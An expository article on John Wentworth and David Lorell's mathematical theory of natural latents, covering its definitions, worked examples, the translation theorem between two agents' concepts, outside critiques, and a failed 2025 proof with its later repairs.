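# Wentworth and Lorell's research on natural latents: results, setbacks and changes of direction since 2023

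## What a natural latent is and why the research began

A natural latent is a variable in a model of the world that meets two mathematical conditions, which are meant to pick out concepts that carry over from one mind to another. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two independent researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want), worked out the definition during 2023. In statistics, a latent variable is one that a model uses but nobody observes directly. For example, people can see the rolls of a loaded die but not its bias, and a model that includes the bias explains the rolls better than one that doesn't.

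Two models can make identical predictions using different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine, but observe that concepts carry over well between minds in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have had most of the concept beforehand, and researchers keep finding recognisably human concepts inside neural networks. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which generalises from such cases, many different minds in the same environment converge on the same high-level concepts. Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to try to turn that hypothesis into a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's.

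### The Plan

Wentworth calls his alignment strategy The Plan and restates it around the end of each year. The first version, *The Plan* (2021), proposed clearing up the confusions about what an agent is and then building an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. The 2023 version changes the second half. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to do interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network represent) that still holds in situations nobody tested. They would then look for a good target among the AI's own concepts and write it into the AI's internals, so that the AI searches for ways to reach that target. Wentworth calls this last step retargeting the search.

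In 2021 Wentworth gave *The Plan* better than even odds of working in time. In the 2022 update, he said he had privately guessed it would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for getting from theory to practice. He treats the 2023 version as a middling good outcome among many possible ones, and says he works on whatever blocks the largest number of them, which for several years he thought was abstraction.

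Wentworth's main example is interpretability. Anyone looking for concepts in a network has to decide what counts as one unit, such as a neuron, a direction in activation space, or a simple component of a weight matrix. Wentworth complained in 2023 that people choose whichever units are easy to measure, find that they respond to several unrelated things, and conclude that networks are hopelessly messy. He takes this apparent mess as a sign that they guessed the units wrong. Translating a network's concepts into human ones also requires work on the human side, because giving part of a network an English label doesn't establish what that part corresponds to in the world.

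Wentworth meets the same problem when he studies agency. People's preferences are about trees and other people, which are latents in their own heads, and hardly ever about quantum fields. But someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, and Wentworth knew of no general way to get from a latent to the real thing it represents.

There is a cheaper hope, which is that networks learn human-like concepts anyway and ordinary training on human feedback then does the rest. Wentworth gave this roughly a 10% chance. He expected the part about concepts to hold, and expected the feedback to fail, because human raters make systematic errors and a network that learns from them faithfully learns the errors as well. Nor did short timelines move him much: he would reconsider the strategy only if the remaining time fell to about 18 to 24 months. (His later updates keep the outline and change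 what he and Lorell do day to day.)

### Where the theory stood in early 2023

The best-developed result was the Telephone Theorem, which concerns a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, like a message whispered down a line. Far enough along the chain, information about the first variable has either been lost or is carried by a quantity that each variable passes on perfectly to the next.

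Wentworth had also defined redundant information as whatever survives when variables in a large collection are redrawn at random many times, one at a time, each given all the others. Anything that survives must have been stored in more than one place. Both ideas describe what happens in a limit, but real systems are finite and only nearly satisfy such conditions. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), the post that introduced the new framework, says that a way to handle approximation had been a major missing piece.

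By then two outside reviews had made much the same point. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose review appeared in March 2023, had hoped for a theory like this for years. Soares had spent many hours in 2022 trying to learn what the theorem on redundant information implied about ordinary objects such as windows and, as far as Soares could tell, it implied nothing. The theorem required infinitely many variables, but there are only finitely many windows. Soares also found a case where the result for infinitely many variables differed from the one that larger and larger finite versions approach.

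Soares's second objection was to the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Roughly, if a small summary captures everything that a large amount of data reveals about some underlying parameter, then the data must follow a distribution of a convenient form. The theorem assumes that a small summary exists, and Soares thought the thing to explain was why such summaries exist at all. Wentworth agreed that this was a real gap. Soares ended up liking Wentworth's intuitions but thought the technical results were oversold.

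Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) reviewed the work more thoroughly in *Natural Abstractions*, where they wrote out full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois result before criticising the programme. They too objected to infinite limits. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases the information before it reaches another galaxy. Most concepts people care about apply at intermediate distances, which the Telephone Theorem does not cover.

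Their other complaints went beyond limits:

- Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another and ignores how hard it is to extract. A scrambling function that is easy to run and infeasible to reverse preserves every bit, yet someone holding the scrambled version can do nothing with it. Two minds could "share" a concept in this useless sense.
- The definitions depend on how one cuts the system into variables. If two particles always sit on the same side of zero, their positions share information. Describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, as physicists often do, and the redundancy disappears.
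- No theorem showed that minds under training or evolution would settle on these abstractions, that the abstractions come in discrete pieces, or that they are small compared with the system. Wentworth had once called a claim of the last kind "basically proven"; he later conceded that this was too strong.
- Claims were often loose and experiments scarce. Wentworth told the reviewers that one proof he had been counting on was wrong, and that he put 80% on the statement itself being false. Almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major test had appeared.

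Chan and colleagues also doubted that abstraction is as much of a bottleneck as The Plan claims. They pointed out that probability theory formally rests on measure theory, yet people do a great deal of useful probability without using measure theory. They offered this as a reason for caution but still thought the direction was worth pursuing.

### Mediation and redundancy

The definition of a natural latent requires some information theory. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, which is one for a fair coin and two for an even choice among four options. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the number of bits still needed to specify Y once X is known, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. The conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ) is the number of bits that X1 reveals about X2 once Λ is known, and it is zero exactly when X1 and X2 are independent given Λ.

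KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q. If an engineer compresses data from P with a code that is ideal for Q, the KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of bits wasted per observation. It is zero only if P and Q agree. Wentworth and Lorell use it as their general measure of error. To measure how far a condition is from holding, they construct the distribution that would satisfy it perfectly and compute the divergence of the true distribution from that one.

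Now let X1 and X2 be two observables, for instance two regions of space or two stretches of time, and let Λ be a latent. Mediation requires that Λ account for everything the observables have in common, up to a small error ε:

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε

Redundancy requires that either observable alone be enough to learn about Λ. In the original, stochastic form, someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other:

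I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

Wentworth (2024), in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, built the theory on a stricter form, in which each observable must nearly fix the value of Λ:

H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε

These entropies are also KL divergences. X1 determines Λ if and only if Λ is independent of an exact copy of itself given X1, since this independence holds only if X1 leaves no uncertainty about Λ. The KL divergence for this condition is the average of −log P[Λ|X1], which is the definition of H(Λ|X1).

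An identity relates the two forms of redundancy:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once both observables are known. It must be small for a deterministic natural latent but can be any size for a stochastic one. So every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but a stochastic natural latent can be far from deterministic.

A die of unknown bias, rolled many times, shows why such randomness is allowed. Redundancy means that dropping any one roll hardly changes what the rest reveal about Λ. The rolls don't reveal the bias exactly, and the exact frequency of each face can't serve as Λ instead, because its last digits carry too much information about individual rolls. Anyone who has the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one can deduce the missing roll. *Natural Latents: The Math* therefore draws a value of the bias at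 random from the range the rolls leave plausible, which adds enough noise to obscure those digits. In the deterministic form, Wentworth uses the bias "to reasonable precision", which either of two batches of 1,000 rolls will nearly always determine.

### A worked example

Let X1 and X2 each take a value from 1 to 4. Both values always fall in the same block, either {1,2} or {3,4}, and are otherwise independent, which leaves eight equally likely pairs. Learning X1 cuts the candidates for X2 from four to two, so X1 and X2 share exactly one bit of information.

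The block label, Λ, is an exact deterministic natural latent. Within a block, X1 and X2 are independent coin flips, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0 and mediation holds. Either number alone determines the block, so H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0.

Other choices of Λ fail one of the two conditions. A constant is trivially a redund, Wentworth and Lorell's word for any latent that satisfies redundancy, but it contains too little information to mediate, and the mediation error is the full shared bit. Setting Λ = X1 mediates perfectly, because X1 gives no further information about X2 once Λ is known. But this Λ contains too much to satisfy redundancy. X2 reveals the block but not which of its two numbers X1 took, so H(Λ|X2) is 1 bit. The block label satisfies both conditions because it contains exactly the shared bit.

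Now suppose the new latent consists of the block label and the result of a fair coin flip independent of both numbers. Mediation still holds exactly. Stochastic redundancy does too, because X1 already determines the block and X2 gives no information about the coin. But H(Λ|X1) rises from 0 to 1 bit, because neither number reveals the coin. With ten such coins it is 10 bits, and every stochastic error is still zero. An agent's "natural" concept could therefore include private noise that no other agent could reconstruct from the world.

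Wentworth and Lorell show that exact natural latents always have this block structure. One exists only if each observable separately determines the value of some common quantity, and the observables are independent given that value. Few real systems meet these conditions exactly, and some have no natural latent even approximately. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias have none, because a single flip provides so little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell's favourite example of an approximate natural latent is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium, where X1 and X2 are the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks. Temperature can be determined very precisely from either chunk, and once it is known, the molecular state of one chunk provides almost no information about the other.

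### Which complaints the definition answered

The new definition no longer relies on infinity, so its conditions can apply to just two variables with four values each. It also allows for approximation through ε. Wentworth listed both among the gains of 2023, along with a third, that the definition works for any probability distribution and needs no diagram of which variables influence which. This answers, at least mathematically, the objection that Soares shared with Chan and colleagues. Someone still has to check whether actual windows have a natural latent. The definition also meets the reviewers' request for precision reasonably well, since its conditions are now inequalities that a critic can test with a single counterexample.

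The complaint about size still applies. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, then X1 itself is a natural latent, however large it is. The theory does a little better on discreteness. Over a given pair of observables, any two deterministic natural latents determine each other, so rival agents cannot end up with different amounts of information. They can still divide that information into different variables, because any reversible mixture of a gas's temperature and pressure meets the conditions as well as the original pair does. Wentworth's 2025 update of *The Plan* describes a partial remedy, which is to look for components of the latent that are natural over different chunks of the system. He also concedes there that the theory has much less to offer on how minds represent information than on which information they need, so the scrambling example is still a valid objection. In the 2023 version,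 Wentworth only hoped for a theorem that training pushes networks towards natural latents.

Natural latents also still depend on the choice of variables, as the block example shows. The same eight outcomes can be described, without losing any information, by X1 and a new variable that records only whether X2 is the lower or higher number in its block. These two variables are independent, a constant is a natural latent, and the block label no longer is. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by assuming that the two agents in their theorem already agree on a way of dividing what they see into X1 and X2.

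## The translation theorem and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell's central result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same world. In the version published in September 2025, both agents assign the same probabilities to the observables X1 and X2, but each explains them with their own latent, ΛA for Alice and ΛB for Bob. Each latent mediates between X1 and X2, meaning that it explains every connection between them. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything, and the two agents may disagree about the rest of the world. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure ΛB determines ΛA, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when ΛA is a natural latent.

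### A mediator determines any redund

Most of the work goes into a result about any two latents over the same observables. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund. X1 and X2 each fix Λ′, so Λ′ is something they have in common. But Λ accounts for everything they have in common, so Λ must contain Λ′. With errors included, the claim is:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2)

To prove it, split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would be left over:

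H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), since extra knowledge never adds uncertainty on average. As for the other term, X1 cannot reveal more about Λ′ alone than about Λ′ and X2 together, so

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2)

The final term is at most H(Λ′|X2), because knowing X1 cannot reduce the uncertainty about Λ′ by more than what remains once X2 is known. Adding the terms gives the bound. If all three errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′ exactly.

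Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams that show which variables depend on which. Their "Dangly Bit Lemma" permits them to hang a new copy of Λ′ from X1 in any diagram, and the diagram's error then grows by at most H(Λ′|X1). They start with the diagram for mediation, in which X1 and X2 depend only on Λ. If one hangs a copy of Λ′ from each observable and then drops the observables, two identical copies of Λ′ remain that depend only on Λ, so Λ must fix their value. The total cost is one mediation error and two redundancy errors. (For more than two observables their bounds get worse as the number grows, so they advise lumping, say, 1,000 die rolls into two batches of 500.)

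In their numerical example, Carol flips a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, because the second batch almost always has the same one. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the remaining uncertainty over all possible pairs of head counts as 0.058 bits. That is about what one would expect, because about 6% of the coins are within roughly 0.03 of fair, and for those the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

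By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This simplified figure counts two redundancy errors of equal size, but the first batch determines its own median exactly. The bound above, which keeps the errors separate, gives 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave that improvement as an exercise.

The median is not itself a natural latent. Two batches with 900 and 905 heads have much more in common than just a majority of heads, so the median doesn't mediate between them.

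### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Λ satisfies both conditions. Every mediator determines Λ because Λ is a redund, so Λ is the smallest mediator. Λ is also the largest redund, since as a mediator it determines every other redund. If two latents are natural, each therefore determines the other, and they differ only in labelling, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Half of the translation theorem follows immediately, because Bob's latent mediates by assumption and therefore determines Alice's if hers is natural. In the earlier example with blocks {1,2} and {3,4}, Alice's latent is the block label. Bob might use the same label under another name, or X1 itself, or both numbers plus a few coin flips of his own. In each case, anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out the block.

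The other half is that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose she knows only that ΛA mediates. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 always mediates. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X1 must determine ΛA. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine ΛA too. ΛA is therefore redundant as well as mediating, which makes it natural.

The argument also holds in the approximate case, with a small loss. If the guarantee holds to within ε bits, each of Alice's redundancy errors is at most ε. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are ε, the guarantee holds to within 2ε bits against any exact mediator. *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, a post from October 2024, had already made the necessary-and-sufficient argument for stochastic latents.

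The Bobs that force Alice to use natural latents are rather strange, since their concepts are just memorised halves of the data. The theorem does not rule out that Alice might be able to translate concepts that aren't natural for a narrower class of agents. Wentworth and Lorell do say that their conditions are the most general ones only "absent further constraints". They also have an intuition, but no theorem, about why real agents would settle on natural latents anyway. An agent that has to make its predictions from a limited amount of information has reason to use the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with losing any single input has reason to track the largest redund.

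"Determines" is also weak here because it applies to Bob's latent as a whole, which may be a huge collection of variables, and Alice's concept could be spread across all of them. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but gives no procedure for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They hope for a similar use in science, where a researcher who sticks to natural latents over parts of the world that the current theory predicts correctly could expect those concepts to survive in the theory that replaces it.

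### The earlier version

In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had a version of the paper that used stochastic latents, for the proceedings of the alignment conference ILIAD. It had a weaker guarantee, that once someone knows Bob's latent, Alice's gives no further information about the observables. It also required the extra condition that the two latents be independent given X1 and X2.

The extra condition is needed because each model describes how its own latent relates to the observables, but not how the two latents relate to each other. Suppose Alice's latent is a private coin flip and Bob's records whether that flip matches some bit of the data. Neither latent alone carries any information about the bit, but together they determine it, so the guarantee fails. Alice can always avoid this by resampling her latent, given the observables, with fresh randomness.

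Wentworth and Lorell later called this version mediocre, mainly because of that caveat. The deterministic form doesn't need the caveat, since no term in the bound depends on how the two latents are related. They switched to the deterministic form in September because they believed they had just proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does. The translation theorem does not rely on that claim.

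### When no natural latent exists

Alice's guarantee applies only if X1 and X2 have a natural latent, and exact natural latents are very fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), a post by an outside researcher, connects them to two older measures of shared information. Gács and Körner (1973) asked how much information two people can both extract with certainty if one sees only X1 and the other only X2. Wyner (1975) asked for the minimum information a perfect mediator needs. The mutual information I(X1;X2) always lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

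Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it. All three measures are then one bit. If a fresh flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner measure drops to zero, because someone who sees X2 can no longer be certain of anything about X1.

So in practice the theory depends on approximate natural latents, and there is a limit to how good those can be. The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

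I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. For a perfect mediator the last term is zero, so these errors add up to the information in Λ beyond what X1 and X2 share. If X1 and X2 follow a joint normal distribution, the best perfect mediator has redundancy errors that approach half a bit each as the correlation approaches 1. Spreading the error more evenly reduces the largest of the three errors, but it still approaches about a fifth of a bit. The deterministic errors in the translation theorem are at least as large.

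The half bit also appears with loaded dice. If two people each have a long run of rolls, pooling the runs halves the variance of their estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. The shared information grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so a fifth of a bit becomes a negligible fraction of it. But Alice can't make her guarantee as tight as she likes just by choosing observables that resemble each other ever more closely.

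The agents also have to divide the world into the same two observables, because the block label stops being a natural latent once X2 is redescribed. However, they need to share only one such division, over one part of the world.

### Tiny mixtures

The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is a bigger problem. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth (2024) showed that their natural latents can differ substantially even when their predictions differ only slightly, as measured by KL divergence.

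Suppose someone feeds a million random bits, X1, into a cable, and X2 is the million bits that come out. X2 equals X1 if the cable works, and is random and unrelated to X1 if the cable is broken. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the cable being broken. Bob gives the same probability to it working.

The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. If the cable works, what comes out is about 2⁵⁰ times as likely under Alice's model as under Bob's, and the reverse holds if it is broken. Each of them also has an excellent natural latent:

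- Alice uses X1 itself. It mediates perfectly, and X1 obviously determines it. X2 determines it too, unless the cable is broken, when a million bits are missing. The error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or roughly 2⁻³⁰ bits, which is less than a billionth of a bit.
- Bob uses an empty latent, which is just a constant, so redundancy holds exactly. The mediation error is the mutual information that Bob expects between the two ends of the cable, again about 2⁻³⁰ bits.

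Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. More generally, with an N-bit cable and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits and the errors are about N × 2⁻ᵏ. If k is twice log₂ N, the errors are about 1/N while the latents differ by N bits. That difference is exponential in the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

Several readers doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so a little evidence should be able to change someone's concepts. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the working and the broken cable, with a probability for each. These are good objections, because fifty bits is small next to a million but is an enormous disagreement about whether the cable works. Still, a person and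 an AI will never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem gives no way to tell which small disagreements are harmless. In a reply to a reader of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell conceded that their theorems "aren't always robust" to approximate agreement on the observables.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers using a different measure of closeness, and judging both agents' latents against a single true distribution. The remedy it develops furthest requires each agent to use a particular kind of natural latent, computed by resampling the observables. Alice draws a fresh X1 from its distribution given the real X2, draws a fresh X2 given the real X1, and uses the two new values as her latent. She doesn't have to search through possible latents, and Wentworth describes the result as competitively optimal, meaning its errors compare well with those of the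 best latent available.

In the cable example, Alice's resampled latent nearly always contains the transmitted string, and Bob's nearly always contains noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal. But if both agents are given the same latent value, their conclusions about X1 and X2 differ by only about 100 bits on average. An addendum from July 2024 proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The addendum calls the bound mediocre, and the bound grows with the number of observables, though the growth hardly matters for two. Resampling also makes Bob's latent almost pure noise, which no observable can reproduce, so the latent is natural only in the stochastic sense and the 2025 guarantee does not cover it.

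### Other extensions from 2024

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if a latent is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions, it is also natural over each of them. The work was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

A larger extension replaces probabilities with programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner, impossible to build, that predicts by favouring the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and gets the kind of drink they expected. The puzzle is how a single example was enough to convey which kind the customer meant.

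Each drink is now a string of data, and so is the latent. Mediation requires that the latent, plus separate details for each drink, give a nearly shortest description of all the drinks together. Redundancy requires that the latent plus some details also give a nearly shortest description of each drink alone, so describing any one drink uses all of the latent. If one string satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, a short program can compute the second string from the first. So if the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, each can translate the other's string into their own.

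To handle several kinds of drink, both inductors try to sort the drinks into groups so that drinks in the same group share a natural latent and different groups share nothing. As before, such a sorting may not exist, but if it does, it is unique. The inductors also have to use the same underlying programming language and agree beforehand on what counts as one drink, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". In the same reply to a reader, Wentworth and Lorell said that this version does tolerate approximate agreement, presumably because it compares descriptions of the same data rather than two probability distributions.

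### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a mind has many overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about when two agents must share a whole system of concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) compares the theory's goals and methods to those of Wentworth's research.

Eisenstat's models have a slot for every group of observables, and each latent goes in the slot for exactly the observables it helps to generate. For example, 36 points on a plane might form four clusters, arranged in two pairs. The centre of a cluster goes in the slot for that cluster's points, the centre of a pair goes in the slot for the points in both its clusters, and the shape that all the clusters share goes in the slot for all 36 points.

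The model's score for each group of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any member of the group. This score can't be lower than the group's own entropy, and a perfect condensation reaches that minimum for every group at once. A model that generates each point from all the previous ones scores badly, because its score for the last few points has to count every earlier point too. In a perfect condensation, any single observable determines all the latents that contribute to it, much as redundancy requires.

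Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observables contain matching bundles of latents that determine each other. Each bundle consists of the latent that contributes to a given group of observables, together with all the latents that contribute to larger groups containing it. The individual latents don't have to match one for one. In the approximate version, some of a concept's information can end up in neighbouring latents.

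The two theories convert into each other fairly easily. A natural latent becomes a condensation, with up to twice the error, when it is placed in the slot for all the observables, each observable is placed in its own slot, and the other slots are left empty. No slot lies above the one for all the observables, so Eisenstat's theorem implies that two exact natural latents determine each other, which is Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result.

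In the other direction, collecting every latent that contributes to more than one observable in a group gives a weaker kind of natural latent. Recovering it may require all but one of the observables. The stronger kind, which can be recovered from any single observable, follows only if the group has no finer structure.

Condensation can therefore describe hierarchies of concepts that a single natural latent cannot. But as *Condensation and relevance* observes, both theories assume that agents already agree on some given variables. And with just two observables, a perfect condensation exists only when an exact natural latent does, so the same 1% of noise rules it out too.

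## The proof that failed in 2025 and its 2026 replacement

Wentworth and Lorell switched to deterministic natural latents in September 2025 because they thought they had proved the conjecture that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists. Two outside researchers found a fatal mistake in the proof that October. A correct proof came in August 2026, but so far only a computer has checked it.

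### The conjecture and the first bounty

The conjecture is easy to prove when all the errors are zero, because the observables then fall into blocks and the block label is a deterministic natural latent. But as Wentworth and Lorell point out, the interesting cases are usually approximate. In those cases, the blocks are not cleanly separated.

For example, the bias of a coin is a reasonable stochastic natural latent over two batches of flips, but the flips don't determine its later digits. If those digits are dropped, each batch comes closer to determining the remaining ones, but the remaining digits explain less of the connection between the batches. A proof along these lines would have to show that some cutoff keeps both kinds of error small.

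On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the errors grow by no more than a small factor, such as 2 or 3. They ruled out bounds that grow with the size of the system, because those are trivial. A constant is always a deterministic latent, and it meets the mediation condition if the permitted error is large enough.

They wanted the result because each definition had an advantage. Deterministic latents made the translation theorem much cleaner. But an agent that reasons with probabilities will often have latents that its observations don't determine, like the exact bias of a coin, so a theory that excluded such latents risked "assuming our way out of reality". Stochastic latents are also easier to look for in data. The three stochastic conditions are symmetric in X1, X2 and Λ, so one only needs to find three measured variables, each of which mediates between the other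 two.

Disproving the conjecture was also hard, because a counterexample has to rule out every possible deterministic latent. One reader built a pair of observables for which seven natural candidates all had more than five times the error of the stochastic latent. But an eighth candidate, the logical AND of the two observables, had only about 2.5 times the error.

### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell published their own three-step proof on 22 August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty.

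The first is resampling, which replaces Λ with a fresh draw, Λ′, from its distribution given X2. Λ′ is independent of X1 given X2, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. An earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, had argued that if the original errors are at most ε, the other redundancy error rises to at most 9ε. Because the three conditions are symmetric, the same theorem also limits the mediation error to 9ε.

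The next step is to take a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good as Λ′ on every condition. "Pareto-optimal" means that reducing any one of its errors would increase another. When one redundancy error is zero, the equations for such an optimum imply that if two values of the latent can both occur with the same value of X2, they must make identical predictions about X1.

The last step merges all such values, which does not increase any of the errors. Each value of X2 is then compatible with only one value of the latent, so X2 determines the latent. The two forms of redundancy differ only by H(Λ|X1,X2), which is now zero, so H(Λ|X1) is also at most 9ε.

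A reader offered an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone in it has goosebumps, but neither sign reveals the exact temperature. The authors explained that the proof would first draw a new temperature given the state of the mirror, and would probably end with a latent that records only whether the temperature is one at which mirrors fog. (This works only if goosebumps start at about the same temperature as fog, as another reader noticed.)

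Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the problem. They planned to drop stochastic latents almost entirely, and expected nearly all their later work to build on the result.

### The mistake

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they began. They decided to study it and improve the factor of 9 instead, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). After about 20 hours, they found that the resampling theorem was wrong.

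The trouble began with a trick Wentworth and Lorell used to replace KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance. KL divergence is hard to work with partly because it is not a true distance, so two distributions can each be close to a third and still be very far from each other. The squared Hellinger distance is based on the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, and it agrees with KL divergence, up to a factor of 2, when the distributions are nearly equal. To get into that range, the proof blanks out the latent most of the time. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so a bound on the ratio of errors that holds for tiny errors should hold for all errors. Three geometric steps of length √ε then add up to at most 3√ε, and squaring gives 9ε.

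But the replacement is valid only if the two distributions give nearly the same probability to each outcome in relative terms. It isn't enough for the absolute differences to be small. Harwood and Gillen illustrated this with two distributions over the outcomes 0 and 1:

P(0) = zp and Q(0) = zq

As z shrinks, both probabilities and the difference between them approach zero, but the ratio of the probabilities remains p/q. Suppose Q makes the outcome 0 a hundred times as likely as P does. For small z, the Hellinger formula then gives about 1.7 times the true KL divergence in one direction and less than half of it in the other. Making z smaller shrinks the formula's result and both true divergences roughly in proportion, so the relative error remains.

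Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the neglected term also goes to zero, because it is multiplied by P. But the term kept in the proof goes to zero at the same rate, and they soon accepted the objection.

Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which resampling raised the error to more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. Lorell helped them strengthen it, and the ratio turned out to have no upper limit. Both teams had seen such cases earlier and blamed rounding errors, which was understandable because almost all the probability sits on one outcome and some of the others have probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before reconsidering.

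A reader later explained that such rare outcomes matter because the theorem's assumptions average the error over the original distribution, while its conclusion averages it over the resampled one. If resampling makes a very rare outcome much more common, an error there counts little in the assumptions but heavily in the conclusion.

Soon after accepting Harwood and Gillen's objection, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% confident that the mistake was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". This was too pessimistic. Gillen spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the conjecture, always found that the best deterministic error was within a factor of two of the stochastic one, and expected that the result could be rescued. Wentworth and Lorell also became more hopeful after they proved, with some help from a language model, that the error from imposing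 both redundancy conditions one after the other is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. But that proof still measures the error from the original distribution, so it doesn't repair the resampling theorem.

The translation theorem still held, because its proof doesn't use resampling. But it was no longer certain that Alice's guarantee applies as widely as the stochastic theory had suggested.

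### A different measure of error

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a partial repair that measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate this divergence, one takes the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then averages the results. It never exceeds one bit, however much the two distributions disagree about rare outcomes, and its square root is a true distance. The geometric argument therefore works without shrinking the errors first.

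With this measure, a resampled latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and each of its other errors is at most 5 times the sum of the three original errors. Lorell's sharper bound for the remaining redundancy error is (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², where ε₁ and ε₂ are the original redundancy errors. If both equal ε, the bound is 9ε, the same as in the failed theorem.

It is unclear how much this rescues, because the translation theorem and the later steps of the August proof both use entropies and KL divergences. Lorell did not know whether the whole theory could or should switch to the new measure, and wanted a better reason for choosing it than that it makes the proof work.

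### Two noisy bits

Harwood and Gillen returned to the original measure and examined how well the simplest deterministic latents do. A constant has only a mediation error, I(X1;X2), which is small when the observables are almost independent. A copy of X1 has only a redundancy error, H(X1|X2), which is small when the observables are almost identical.

Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits that differ 1% of the time. A latent that copies one of the bits then has an error of 0.08 bits, and a constant latent has an error of 0.92 bits. If the bits differ 11% of the time, both errors are about 0.5 bits, and no other deterministic latent does better.

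A stochastic latent can compromise between the two. Let Λ be a bit that matches X1 and X2 95% of the time when they agree, and is a fair coin flip when they differ. The mediation error is about 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is about 0.10, for a total of about 0.275. The deterministic total is 1.82 times as large, which is the worst ratio that Harwood and Gillen found for fair bits. Many hours of searching through observables with two or three values each produced no worse ratio.

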